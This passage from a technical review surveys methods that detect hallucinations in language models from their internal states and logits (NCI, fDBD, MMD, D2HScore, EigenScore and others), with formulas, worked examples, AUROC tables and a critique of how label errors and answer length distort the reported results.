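| Logits of A, B and C | 2, 1, −2 | 1.1, 1, −1.1 |
| Probability of A | 0.72 | 0.50 |
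| NCI | 0.894 | 0.740 |
| Normalised distance to B | 0.316 | 0.048 |
| Normalised distance to C | 0.894 | 0.740 |
| fDBD, average of B and C | 0.605 | 0.394 |

The vector (2, 1) has length 2.236, so NCI is 2/2.236 = 0.894. For B, the logit gap is 1 and the two weight vectors are 1.414 apart, which gives a distance of 0.707, or 0.316 after dividing by 2.236. For C, the gap is 4 and the weight vectors are 2 apart, so the distance is 2, or 0.894 after dividing. The value for C equals NCI only because C's weight vector points in the opposite direction to A's.

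The distance to C is an underestimate. The nearest point where A and C tie is (0, 1), but B has the highest logit there. The nearest point where no logit exceeds C's is the origin, 2.236 away.

Moving from (2, 1) to (1.1, 1) brings B almost level with A. NCI falls by only 17%, while the distance to B falls by 85%. Averaging in C makes the fall in distance smaller, so the choice of $k$ could matter.

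### Replacing the training mean

Both formulas need $\mu$, but a language model's training text is so varied that even a sample of it could give a biased estimate. Liu and colleagues replace the mean with the point where the language head is least able to choose, that is, where the logits vary least across the vocabulary:

$$\hat h_\star = -(W^\top P W)^{\dagger}\, W^\top P\, b$$

The rows of $W$ are the weight vectors, $b$ holds the constants, $P$ subtracts the average over the vocabulary, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, which exists even for matrices with no ordinary inverse. If A in the example had a constant of 1, the point would be (−0.5, 0.5), where all three logits equal 0.5.

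Llama 3.2 3B has no constants in its language head, so the point is simply the origin. Both scores then reduce to logits divided by lengths:

$$s_{\text{NCI}} = \frac{z_{\hat c}}{\lVert h\rVert}, \qquad \frac{\tilde D(h,c)}{\lVert h\rVert} = \frac{z_{\hat c}-z_c}{\lVert w_{\hat c}-w_c\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}$$

Liu and colleagues compared the origin, as a stand-in for the mean, with a mean estimated from the training questions of CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. NCI had an AUROC of 0.661 with the origin. With the estimated mean, it had 0.628, slightly below perplexity's 0.632. They made this comparison only for NCI, on one model and one dataset.

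### One score for a whole answer

Each token gets its own score, and the answer's score is the average over its $T$ tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s(h_t)$$

As with token distances, a single bad step in a long answer barely changes the average, but uncertainty in generated text tends to be concentrated in a few places. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) plots the entropy of the next-token probabilities through an answer and finds it near zero at most steps, with sharp spikes at a few.

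Other work suggests that the average discards useful information. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) found that the shape and extremes of the distribution of an answer's token entropies help identify hallucinations even when the mean is known. Its score combines the mean with the maximum. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) found that signals computed from logits detect the first token of a hallucinated passage better than later ones, and that none of the signals it tested worked at every position.

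Another potential problem is that random sampling may not pick the token with the highest logit, but this made little difference in practice. Across four sampling temperatures, with five runs at each, average AUROCs on CSQA ranged from 0.660 to 0.679 for NCI, 0.682 to 0.693 for fDBD, and 0.621 to 0.635 for perplexity. Scoring the sampled token instead of the most probable one changed NCI's average by at most about 0.2 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that an unlikely token soon leads the model into uncertain states, which the scores reflect.

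### Results by model and task

Besides CSQA, the tests cover GSM8K (school arithmetic), AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) and TruthfulQA. On all but TruthfulQA, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and any wrong final answer counts as a hallucination. The table gives AUROCs.

| Model and dataset | Perplexity | NCI | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, CSQA | 0.632 | 0.661 | 0.692 |
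| Llama 3.2 3B, AQuA | 0.729 | 0.744 | 0.762 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.682 | 0.678 |
| Qwen 3 8B, CSQA | 0.587 | 0.667 | 0.669 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B, AQuA | 0.654 | 0.701 | 0.696 |
| Qwen 3 32B, CSQA | 0.584 | 0.645 | 0.657 |
| Qwen 3 32B, GSM8K | 0.769 | 0.758 | 0.806 |
| Qwen 3 32B, AQuA | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.654 |

For Llama, Liu and colleagues used training questions to choose $k = 1{,}000$ on CSQA and $k = 100$ on AQuA. The other rows use the whole vocabulary. On GSM8K with Llama, fDBD reached 0.764, compared with 0.696 for perplexity and 0.739 for Max P, a baseline that uses the largest softmax probability.

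fDBD beats perplexity in every row, usually by 3 to 8 points, and NCI does so in all but one. But the AQuA results come from only 254 questions, which gives an AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.03, so the smaller differences there mean little. And 0.692 on CSQA still means that fDBD ranks three in ten pairs of right and wrong answers the wrong way round.

Scores were higher with Qwen 2.5 7B. fDBD with a tuned $k$ reached 0.725 on CSQA, 0.772 on GSM8K and 0.782 on AQuA, and NCI was within 1.5 points of it on all three datasets. Among the Qwen 3 models on CSQA, fDBD led the best simple baseline by about 6 points at both 8 and 32 billion parameters, compared with 2 points at 0.6 billion and under 1 point at 1.7 billion.

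Perplexity is not always the strongest baseline. On CSQA with Llama, Max P scored 0.660, practically the same as NCI. It also scored 0.660 on AQuA, but NCI scored 0.744. On four of the Qwen 3 models, Max P scored exactly 0.500, which suggests that every answer got the same score and that this baseline may not have been working properly in those tests.

TruthfulQA questions can be answered correctly in many wordings, so Liu and colleagues had another language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, judge each answer against a reference. The labels therefore include any mistakes it made. Park and colleagues' separator vector reached 0.842 on the same dataset, but they used a larger Llama model, judged answers differently, and trained the vector with labelled examples.

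The scores add very little computing time. Llama took 31.9 milliseconds per token on its own, 32.5 with NCI and 32.7 with fDBD, compared to 32.9 with perplexity.

Liu and colleagues say that the advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where right and wrong answers are often only a few tokens long, but they give no figures. The scores therefore seem to gain from accumulating small differences over a long chain of reasoning, since short answers should be easier if averaging mainly diluted the signal.

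### Deviation or indecision?

Neural collapse is the best reason to call these scores measures of deviation. If each token's hidden states cluster around its weight vector, a state poorly aligned with that vector lies away from the token's normal data.

That reasoning is less secure for language models than for image classifiers. In full neural collapse, the class means spread out at the widest equal angles possible, which requires at least $C-1$ dimensions for $C$ classes. An ImageNet ResNet-50 has enough, with 2,048 dimensions for 1,000 classes, but Llama 3.2 3B has only 3,072 dimensions for 128,256 tokens. A language model also cannot bring its training error to zero, because the same text can continue in many ways. Liu and Qin argue that a partial trend towards collapse is enough for images. For language models, Liu and colleagues show that wrong answers on CSQA have lower alignment on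 average, but this would also happen if the model were merely undecided.

Replacing the origin with an estimated mean made NCI worse, which is also evidence against reading NCI as a measure of deviation from normal data. The mean was estimated from CSQA questions, the same kind as the test questions, so it should have described normal data well. This evidence is only suggestive, because the CSQA mean may still be far from the mean of all the training text. The origin has a clearer meaning as the point of maximum uncertainty, where every token gets the same probability.

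For fDBD, the evidence from images is more direct. Liu and Qin tested the parts of the score separately on ImageNet, with these AUROCs.

| Score | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the training mean | 0.478 | 0.586 | 0.590 | 0.419 |
| Distance to the boundaries | 0.905 | 0.856 | 0.831 | 0.868 |
| Boundary distance divided by distance from the mean | 0.937 | 0.870 | 0.843 | 0.921 |

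Distance from the mean, the only part that measures deviation, was nearly useless alone, but dividing by it improved results by 1 to 5 points.

The language-model version of fDBD gets most of its signal from the most probable rival token. On CSQA, it scored 0.686 with that rival alone, 0.692 with 1,000 rivals and 0.682 with the whole vocabulary. With one rival, fDBD is the gap between the two highest logits, divided by two lengths. That gap is a common measure of indecision. *BEACON* (2026), a detector that combines many signals, includes the gap's mean, minimum and variance among its inputs and interprets a small gap as near-equal competition between tokens.

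In the three-token example, a distance detector and the output-layer scores can give different results. Suppose all normal hidden states for token A lie close to (2, 1). A state at (2, −1) is then about two units from any normal state, and a distance detector with a narrow reference set would flag it. But its NCI is still 0.894, and its fDBD rises from 0.605 to 0.921 because its distance to B is now much larger. Now suppose many normal states lie at (1, 1), where A and B are two words for the same thing. A distance detector would pass a state there, even though the state's distance to B is 0, the lowest possible.

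Liu and colleagues mostly describe their method in these terms. In their summary for general readers, they write that the method tracks uncertainty in the model's next-word predictions. They also connect it with their earlier finding that noise in the middle layers changes hallucinated answers more than correct ones, as one would expect if the hallucinated answers came from states close to a boundary.

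Indecision is still useful to measure. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* examines wrong answers for which the model had given the correct concept substantial probability. The most probable token for that concept had an average probability of only 0.26, about a third of the value in comparable correct answers. The concept's probability was split among several ways of writing it, which allowed a wrong token to be chosen.

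If both kinds of score measure indecision, a plausible reason fDBD beats perplexity is that probabilities level off as the logit gap grows. With two tokens, a logit gap of 10 gives the winner a probability of 0.99995 and a gap of 20 gives it practically 1, so the two steps contribute almost equally to perplexity even though the boundary distance doubles. Since most steps in an answer are nearly certain, fDBD may pick up differences among them that perplexity misses. Liu and colleagues did not include a plain logit gap among their baselines, so it is unclear how much dividing by lengths helps.

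NCI and fDBD should both miss a false answer that the model strongly favours, such as Chicago as Obama's birthplace, because the hidden state can be well aligned with that token's weight vector and far from every decision boundary. Both scores use the same logits that determine the answer's probability, which failed to detect such falsehoods in the tests by Cheang and colleagues.

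## Can an answer be compared with its own prompt, layers or alternatives?

A detector can also work without a stored set of correct answers, by measuring how far an answer's hidden states lie from those of the prompt, how much they change from layer to layer, or how much several answers to the same question differ. Most of these detectors still need labelled answers for some other purpose, and their designers disagree about whether a hallucination should produce a large distance or a small one.

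### Prompt against answer

*Attention Head Embeddings with Trainable Deep Kernels for Hallucination Detection in LLMs* (Oblovatny, Bazarova and Zaytsev, 2025) compares the vectors of the prompt's tokens with those of the answer's tokens. The method is for systems that answer from a supplied text, mainly to detect answers that the text doesn't support.

Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets of points:

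$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(p,p')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(p,a)] + \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are prompt tokens, $a$ and $a'$ are answer tokens, and the kernel $k$ increases with the similarity of two vectors. Oblovatny and colleagues use the negative of a distance raised to a power, and they choose the power by search. When the power is 1, MMD² is twice the average distance between the two sets, minus the average distance within each set.

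Suppose a prompt has two tokens, at 0 and 2 on a line, and an answer has two tokens, at 3 and 5. The four distances between the sets are 3, 5, 1 and 3, which average 3. The tokens within each set are 2 apart, so MMD² is 2 × 3 − 2 − 2 = 2. If the answer's tokens were at 5 and 7 instead, the average distance between the sets would be 5, and MMD² would be 2 × 5 − 2 − 2 = 6.

Oblovatny and colleagues found that hallucinated answers lie closer to the prompt than supported ones, contrary to their expectation, so they treat a small MMD as a warning. They argue that a correct answer takes more computation, which moves the hidden states away from the prompt, while a hallucination may be a "lazy" rewording of the prompt. They also found that supported and hallucinated answers took similar shares of their wording from the prompt. Hallucinations therefore reuse the source text too, but this doesn't explain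 why they would lie closer to it.

The method computes MMD separately for each attention head, using that head's output vectors, and averages the results over at most six heads. Choosing these heads requires labelled answers. Oblovatny and colleagues rank the heads by how well a small distance predicts a hallucination, so a head where hallucinated answers lay farther from the prompt would rank at the bottom. Their results therefore show that in some heads, hallucinated answers lie nearer to the prompt, but don't show that this is true in general.

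A second version also trains the kernel. A small recurrent network compresses each vector before the distance calculation, and training increases the distance for supported answers and reduces it for hallucinated ones. Another network reconstructs the original vectors, to help keep the compression from discarding too much. The table gives AUROCs for the chat version of Llama 2 7B. RAGTruth contains answers and summaries that people have checked against source documents, and SQuAD contains questions about short passages. The attention-pooling probe is a classifier that learns how to weight the model's activations.

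| Detector | RAGTruth, questions | RAGTruth, summaries | CoQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.588 | 0.649 | 0.632 | 0.541 |
| SAPLMA | 0.731 | 0.638 | 0.800 | 0.967 |
| Attention-pooling probe | 0.652 | 0.640 | 0.933 | 0.977 |
| MMD, fixed kernel | 0.741 | 0.675 | 0.886 | 0.979 |
| MMD, trained kernel | 0.770 | 0.707 | 0.898 | 0.988 |

Training the kernel added 1 to 3 points. With Mistral 7B, the trained version scored higher than SAPLMA on RAGTruth questions (0.865 against 0.841) and CoQA, but lower on RAGTruth summaries (0.664 against 0.714) and SQuAD.

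The choice of heads mattered more than the exact distance measure. On CoQA, the fixed kernel scored 0.886 with selected heads and 0.614 with selected whole layers. The plain average distance between prompt and answer tokens did nearly as well as MMD for Llama, scoring 0.718 on RAGTruth questions. For Mistral it did better, scoring 0.812 compared with 0.772 for MMD.

### Layer against layer

A hidden state changes as it passes through the network, and several detectors look for hallucinations in the size or pattern of that change. Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *HALLUSHIFT*, compare each token's hidden state at layer $\ell$ with its hidden state two layers later. They use two measures:

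$$W(\mu_\ell,\mu_{\ell+2}) = \inf_{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim\gamma}\lVert u-v\rVert, \qquad C(h_\ell,h_{\ell+2}) = \frac{h_\ell^\top h_{\ell+2}}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+2}\rVert}$$

$C$ is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance between two probability distributions $\mu$, which the method computes by applying softmax to the hidden states. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving a probability of 0.3 by two units counts as 0.6. The method takes the same measurements on the attention outputs, averages everything over the answer's tokens, and adds features of the token probabilities, such as the lowest top probability in the answer. A small neural network, trained on labelled answers, turns these features into a score. In the main tests, it trains on three quarters of each dataset.

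For Llama 2 7B, HalluShift had a higher AUROC than HaloScope on TruthfulQA (0.899 against 0.786), TriviaQA (0.890 against 0.774) and CoQA (0.876 against 0.764), but a lower one on TyDi QA (0.876 against 0.940). HaloScope uses far fewer labels, so a fairer comparison is with the network that Du and colleagues trained on real labels, which reached 0.810 on TruthfulQA. HalluShift is still 9 points ahead, although the test set, a quarter of TruthfulQA, has only about 200 questions.

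Much of the score comes from the changes between layers. On TruthfulQA, the Wasserstein features alone scored 0.815, the cosine features 0.809, and both together 0.846. Adding the probability features raised the score to 0.899. Because the network learns from labels how to weigh each feature, HalluShift works whether hallucinated answers change more or less than correct ones.

Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D2HScore*, use no labels, so they have to fix the direction in advance. They assume that a good answer contains varied tokens and that the model keeps developing its main ideas from layer to layer. The method measures variety by the average distance of an answer's $T$ tokens from their centre $c_\ell$, averaged over all $L$ layers:

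$$\text{Dispersion} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_{\ell,t}-c_\ell\rVert$$

For development, it selects the tokens that receive the most attention from the answer's last token. It averages their vectors at each layer to get $\bar h_\ell$ and measures how far this average moves:

$$\text{Drift} = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \lVert \bar h_{\ell+1}-\bar h_\ell\rVert$$

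Suppose a two-token answer has vectors (0, 0) and (2, 0) at one layer and (2, 4) and (6, 4) at the next. The centres are (1, 0) and (4, 4). The tokens lie 1 unit from the centre at the first layer and 2 units at the second, so the dispersion is the average, 1.5. If both tokens count as important, the drift is the distance between the centres, which is 5. D2HScore rescales the dispersion and drift to a common range and averages them, and a low result is a warning that the answer may be hallucinated.

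The table compares its AUROC with the best AUROC among seven other methods that need no labels. TheoremQA questions require applying scientific theorems, and Belebele tests reading comprehension.

| Model and method | GSM8K | TheoremQA | MMLU | Belebele |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, D2HScore | 0.622 | 0.632 | 0.602 | 0.722 |
| Llama 2 7B, best other | 0.614 | 0.614 | 0.624 | 0.601 |
| Qwen 1.5 7B, D2HScore | 0.745 | 0.759 | 0.652 | 0.613 |
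| Qwen 1.5 7B, best other | 0.737 | 0.714 | 0.646 | 0.551 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 8B, D2HScore | 0.653 | 0.668 | 0.931 | 0.985 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 8B, best other | 0.652 | 0.596 | 0.927 | 0.947 |

D2HScore usually scored highest, though often by a point or less. The strongest competing method was usually Chain-of-Embedding, an older method that averages an answer's hidden states at each layer and measures the size and angle of the average's change from layer to layer. The very high scores for DeepSeek-Llama, a model trained to write out long reasoning, warrant some caution. Perplexity also reached 0.884 on MMLU and 0.924 on Belebele with this model. Ding and colleagues cut off all outputs at 1,024 tokens, so some of the wrong answers may have been unfinished reasoning, which is much easier to detect than a false claim.

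### Learning the pattern from labels

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, avoid fixing a direction by training on labelled answers, as Dasgupta and colleagues do. Their method, SIVR, compares all of a token's layers at once instead of comparing neighbours. It treats the token's hidden states as a cloud of points, one per layer, and computes two measures of the cloud's spread:

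$$v_t = \log\det(\Sigma_t + \alpha I), \qquad c_t = 1 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \hat h_{\ell,t} \right\rVert$$

$\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the token's vectors across layers, and its determinant measures the volume they occupy. The small constant $\alpha$ keeps the determinant above zero. The second measure, circular variance, is computed after scaling every vector to unit length, so it depends only on direction. For two vectors, it is 0 if they point the same way, 0.29 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are opposite.

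SIVR also uses the entropy of the next-token probabilities and ten principal components of the hidden states. It then passes the whole sequence to a small transformer, which learns where in an answer a change matters. In one example, the model wrote that Praia is a city in Portugal (it is the capital of Cape Verde), and the spread across layers rose sharply at "Portugal".

The main results are AUROCs averaged over twelve datasets. Some datasets contain questions, on subjects from trivia to medicine and mathematics, and the others contain statements that the model must judge true or false. The results also include an independent test of Vazhentsev and colleagues' regression on token distances and probability.

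| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.663 | 0.658 |
| Regression on distances and probability | 0.712 | 0.746 |
| SAPLMA | 0.747 | 0.767 |
| SIVR | 0.795 | 0.809 |

The regression on distances beat perplexity but did worse than SAPLMA, which uses the hidden states directly. SIVR's advantage comes only partly from the spread across layers. In a separate test with Ministral 8B, the two measures of spread alone scored 0.713. Adding entropy raised this to 0.763, and the full method reached 0.781. A version that used only the hidden states scored 0.755.

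*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also trains a small network, but this one takes as input the hidden states of a single middle layer, so it doesn't measure movement between layers, despite its name. It adds a score that can be computed from the question alone, before the model starts to answer. GPT-4o provided the training labels by judging whether each answer was correct.

With Qwen 2.5 7B, DRIFT reached an AUROC of 0.873 on TriviaQA and 0.840 on WebQuestions, a set of questions about people, places and other entities, using the question alone. Including the answer raised these to 0.940 and 0.877. DRIFT therefore largely detects whether the model is likely to know the answer, which fits the signal for unfamiliar names that Ferrando and colleagues found. Bhatnagar and colleagues expect the method to catch errors from missing knowledge, but not from false training data or faulty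 reasoning.

Detection worked best at intermediate layers. On WebQuestions, it peaked around layer 20 of 28 for Qwen and layer 14 of 32 for Llama 2 7B. Bhatnagar and colleagues suggest that the last layers discard information about confidence because the model doesn't need it to choose the next token.

### Answer against answer

The oldest of these methods asks the model the same question several times. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, reasoned that a model that knows the answer will keep giving it, while one that doesn't will produce answers with different meanings. They sampled ten answers to each question and took the hidden state of each answer's last token at the middle layer. Semantic entropy applies the same idea to the text of the answers. EigenScore measures disagreement between the vectors instead:

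$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

$K$ is the number of answers, and $\Sigma$ is the $K \times K$ matrix of covariances between their vectors. The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma + \alpha I$, with $\alpha = 0.001$. A high score means the model may be hallucinating. The method needs no labels.

Suppose, as an idealised case, that each vector has variance 1, answers with the same meaning have identical vectors, and answers with different meanings are uncorrelated. If all ten answers agree, $\Sigma$ has one eigenvalue of 10 and nine of zero, and the score is −5.99. If all ten differ, every eigenvalue is 1 and the score is 0. An even split between two meanings gives −5.20, and a split of nine to one gives −5.31. The score therefore depends mostly on the number of distinct meanings, and one stray answer raises it almost as much as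 an even split does. It also depends on the vectors' length. If all ten answers differ, doubling that length adds 1.39 to the score.

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on two early Llama models and OPT 6.7B. EigenScore beat perplexity, the energy score and a comparison of the answers' wording on CoQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. It beat the wording comparison by up to 5.6 AUROC points on CoQA and up to 8.9 on SQuAD. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words long, perplexity did best.

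EigenScore cannot flag a false answer that the model repeats ten times, because the vectors are then similar. Chen and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with a technique from OOD detection. They believe that unusually large or small values in the hidden states cause overconfident answers, so they clip these values before computing the score.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to EigenScore. For Llama 2 7B, Dasgupta and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.740 on TriviaQA and 0.717 on CoQA, both about 2 points above perplexity, but 0.519 on TruthfulQA and 0.464 on TyDi QA, both below perplexity. Oblovatny and colleagues measured only 0.585 on CoQA with the chat version of that model, even with 20 extra answers per question. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) reports values below 0.83 on its smaller models, lower than the 0.842 and 0.861 of a newer method.

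Some of this variation may come from answer length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found correlations of 0.83 and 0.89 between EigenScore and answer length. Test conditions also differ between papers, so Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, ran 16 detectors, including EigenScore, under one protocol on 17 datasets. They found that detectors' performance depends on both the task and the model, and that access to hidden states raises the best achievable score but does not guarantee a higher score.

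### More spread or less?

Two other detectors also measure the spread of tokens within a single answer, but unlike D2HScore, they treat a large spread as a sign of hallucination. LLM-Check (2024), as described in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025), uses the log-determinant of the covariance of the answer's token vectors as its hallucination score. *D-Score* (2026) is based on the assumption that hidden states spread over more directions when what the model writes conflicts with what it represents internally.

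| Method | Quantity | Expected in a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | distance between prompt and answer | smaller |
| D2HScore | spread within one answer, movement between layers | smaller |
| LLM-Check | spread within one answer | larger |
| D-Score | number of directions within one answer | larger |
| EigenScore | spread between several answers | larger |

EigenScore and D2HScore can both be right, because EigenScore measures variety across answers and D2HScore measures variety within one. A model that doesn't know someone's birthplace might name a different city in each of ten answers, always in the same short, uniform sentence. The answers would differ from one another, but each would have little variety inside it.

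The conflict between D2HScore and the other two single-answer methods is more direct, but part of it may arise because they define spread differently. For example, one answer might have tokens at (±3, ±0.1), in all four combinations of signs, and another at (±1, ±1). The average distance from the centre is 3.00 for the first and 1.41 for the second, so D2HScore measures more spread in the first. The determinant of the covariance is 0.09 for the first and 1 for the second, so LLM-Check measures more spread in the second. Both kinds of method could flag the same hallucination if its tokens stay close together but vary in many directions.

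The type of task is a less convincing explanation. Ding and colleagues illustrate low spread with arithmetic, where a correct solution may need more varied steps than a wrong one. But their score also performed better than chance on exam questions and reading comprehension, and its direction was the same on every task.

The evidence that the model matters is better. In tests by Srey and colleagues, one version of Chain-of-Embedding had an AUROC of 0.654 on SciQ with Llama 3.2 3B and 0.323 with Llama 3.1 8B. The second value is so far below 0.5 that reversing the score would have produced a moderately good detector. The task and formula were the same, so the difference must come from the models and their answers. Srey and colleagues also found that a simple classifier trained on Chain-of-Embedding's two measurements, size and angle, consistently did better than the fixed formula.

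The choice of layer could matter too. D2HScore averages over the whole network, EigenScore uses one middle layer, and the MMD method selects heads that already show the expected direction. Settling this would require applying the same measure at every layer to the same answers.

Labels let a detector learn the direction for a particular model, but what it learns may not hold for other kinds of question. When Srey and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, the AUROC of their spread and entropy features fell by 12 points on average, to 0.606. The AUROC of a version using the hidden states themselves fell by 22 points, to 0.494. DRIFT transferred better, with most AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.88 from the question alone, but three of its four datasets consist of short factual questions, so the questions changed less between training and testing.

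## Do the scores track falsehood or something that accompanies it?

A high AUROC shows that a detector separates answers labelled false from answers labelled true, but not why. The labels may contain errors that favour the detector, or the false answers may be longer than the true ones or come from harder questions. Any of these can raise the AUROC of a score that does not track falsehood itself.

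### How answers get their labels

Checking thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so researchers usually compare each one with a reference answer automatically. The strictest method, exact match, accepts an answer only if its words are the same as the reference's. Text overlap is more lenient. ROUGE-L, a common measure of it, finds the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of that sequence by the length of the answer gives the precision $P$, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives the recall $R$. The score combines the two:

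$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An answer counts as correct if $F_1$ exceeds a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5.

*The Illusion of Progress* gives examples of answers that $F_1$ mislabels. Asked for the date of *Pride and Prejudice*, the model gave a correct twelve-word sentence that also named Jane Austen. The reference answer is "1813", so recall is 1, precision is 1/12, and the $F_1$ of 0.15 makes the answer count as a hallucination. Asked for the length of a television season, the model wrote "23 episodes", while the reference is "24 episodes". One of the two words matches, so $F_1$ is 0.5 and the wrong answer counts as correct at a threshold of 0.3.

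A third method uses another language model as a judge to label each answer correct or incorrect, given the question and the reference. *The Illusion of Progress* used GPT-4o mini this way to re-examine results based on ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered about 11,600 questions from three datasets. The judge's labels counted refusals as hallucinations. The table gives AUROCs with no example answers in the prompt on NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. Effective rank estimates how many directions the hidden states spread over, and semantic entropy measures disagreement in meaning among sampled answers.

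| Score | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge labels | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| EigenScore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Effective rank | 0.825 | 0.632 | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Answer length | 0.834 | 0.616 | 0.934 | 0.634 |

For both models, the best detector is answer length with ROUGE-L labels and semantic entropy with the judge's labels. The paper calculates its headline figure, a 45.9% drop for perplexity, by dividing the difference by the lower value. Relative to the original value of 0.852, the drop is 31%.

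Mistral's results change most because ROUGE-L marked most of its correct answers wrong. The judge marked 39.0% of its answers to these questions correct, compared with 7.8% for ROUGE-L. Adding five example answers to the prompt made Mistral's answers more like the references and narrowed the difference. EigenScore for Mistral lost an average of 16 points across the three datasets without examples and 7 points with them.

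Three people rated each of 200 Mistral answers to check the judge. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.72 between the judge and the raters and 0.14 between ROUGE-L and the raters. The sample overrepresented answers on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so it exaggerates how often ROUGE-L is wrong. ROUGE-L matched the judge's labels better than four other automatic measures did, with an AUROC of 0.878 for Llama's answers. It therefore ranks answers fairly well, and much of the mislabelling probably comes from applying one fixed threshold to answers of very different lengths.

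### How label errors change a ranking

Label errors are less harmful if they have nothing to do with the detector. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, work out the effect. Let $p$ be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and $q$ the share of answers labelled false that really are false. If the errors are independent of the score, their formula simplifies to

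$$\hat A - 0.5 = (p+q-1)(A-0.5)$$

where $A$ is the true AUROC and $\hat A$ the measured one. With $p = q = 0.9$, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have 0.74, and one with 0.70 appears to have 0.66. Both look worse than they are, but the better one still comes first.

Labeling errors can change how detectors rank when the errors depend on the same property as a detector's score. ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers as wrong even when they are correct. Long answers also tend to have a low sequence probability, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. When ROUGE-L mislabels a long correct answer as wrong, a detector based on sequence probability is scored as right for flagging it.

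Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty scores against seven ways of labelling answers as correct or incorrect, on four datasets and four models. Answer length detected incorrect answers well when the labels came from text overlap or embedding similarity, but ranked last when the labels came from model judges. On 450 answers, each rated by four people, a prompted model judge and AlignScore agreed best with the human ratings. Vazhentsev and colleagues used AlignScore for most of their datasets. HaloScope, PALE and the separator vector relied on BLEURT, which neither Santilli's nor Vazhentsev's group checked against human ratings.

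If a model judge labels the answers and also helps compute the detector's score, its errors may affect both the labels and the score. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking any judge against human judgments before using it on a new task.

### Length

Better labels reduce the advantage of length but don't remove it. With the judge's labels and five example answers in the prompt, *The Illusion of Progress* reports these AUROCs, averaged over the three datasets.

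| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |

Wrong answers were longer in these tests, perhaps because a model elaborates on an early mistake. Length is therefore useful evidence on these datasets, but it doesn't show whether a particular long answer is true. EigenScore rises steeply with length, so its similar performance could come largely from length too. In a further experiment, four repetitions of the sentences in Mistral's answers, with no change in content, raised the AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964, measured with ROUGE-L labels.

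A simple control is to report length as a separate detector. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) does this in a comparison of 46 scores, including Mahalanobis distances and semantic entropy. The four tasks are answering from a supplied text, answering short factual questions, giving long factual answers, and refusing to describe things that don't exist. The relation between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely and was often weak. The ranking of the scores also changed substantially between tasks and models, although some poor performers stayed near the bottom.

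### Wording, subject and difficulty

In some datasets, the wording of the answers helps identify the false ones. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that four of the six datasets it examined put both a correct and a false answer into the model's prompt. A control score computed from the words of the two answers, without using the model, had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used collection with false answers written by ChatGPT, and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. The paper's own classifier, trained on hidden states, reached 0.96 on HaluEval, but its AUROC fell to 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers to the same questions.

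These faults don't apply to every study that uses the same questions. Most detectors tested on TruthfulQA in earlier comparisons scored answers the model itself had written, so a second answer in the prompt couldn't reveal the label.

The kind of task can have a similar effect. If a model makes more mistakes on one kind of task than on another, a score that only reflects the task will separate true from false answers. Computing the AUROC within each task controls for this. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained classifiers to find unsupported statements in RAGTruth's summaries and other answers. The AUROC was 0.894 with all tasks pooled and 0.859 when computed for each task and then averaged. Differences between tasks therefore accounted for about 3.5 points of the pooled figure, and most of the detector's performance remained without them.

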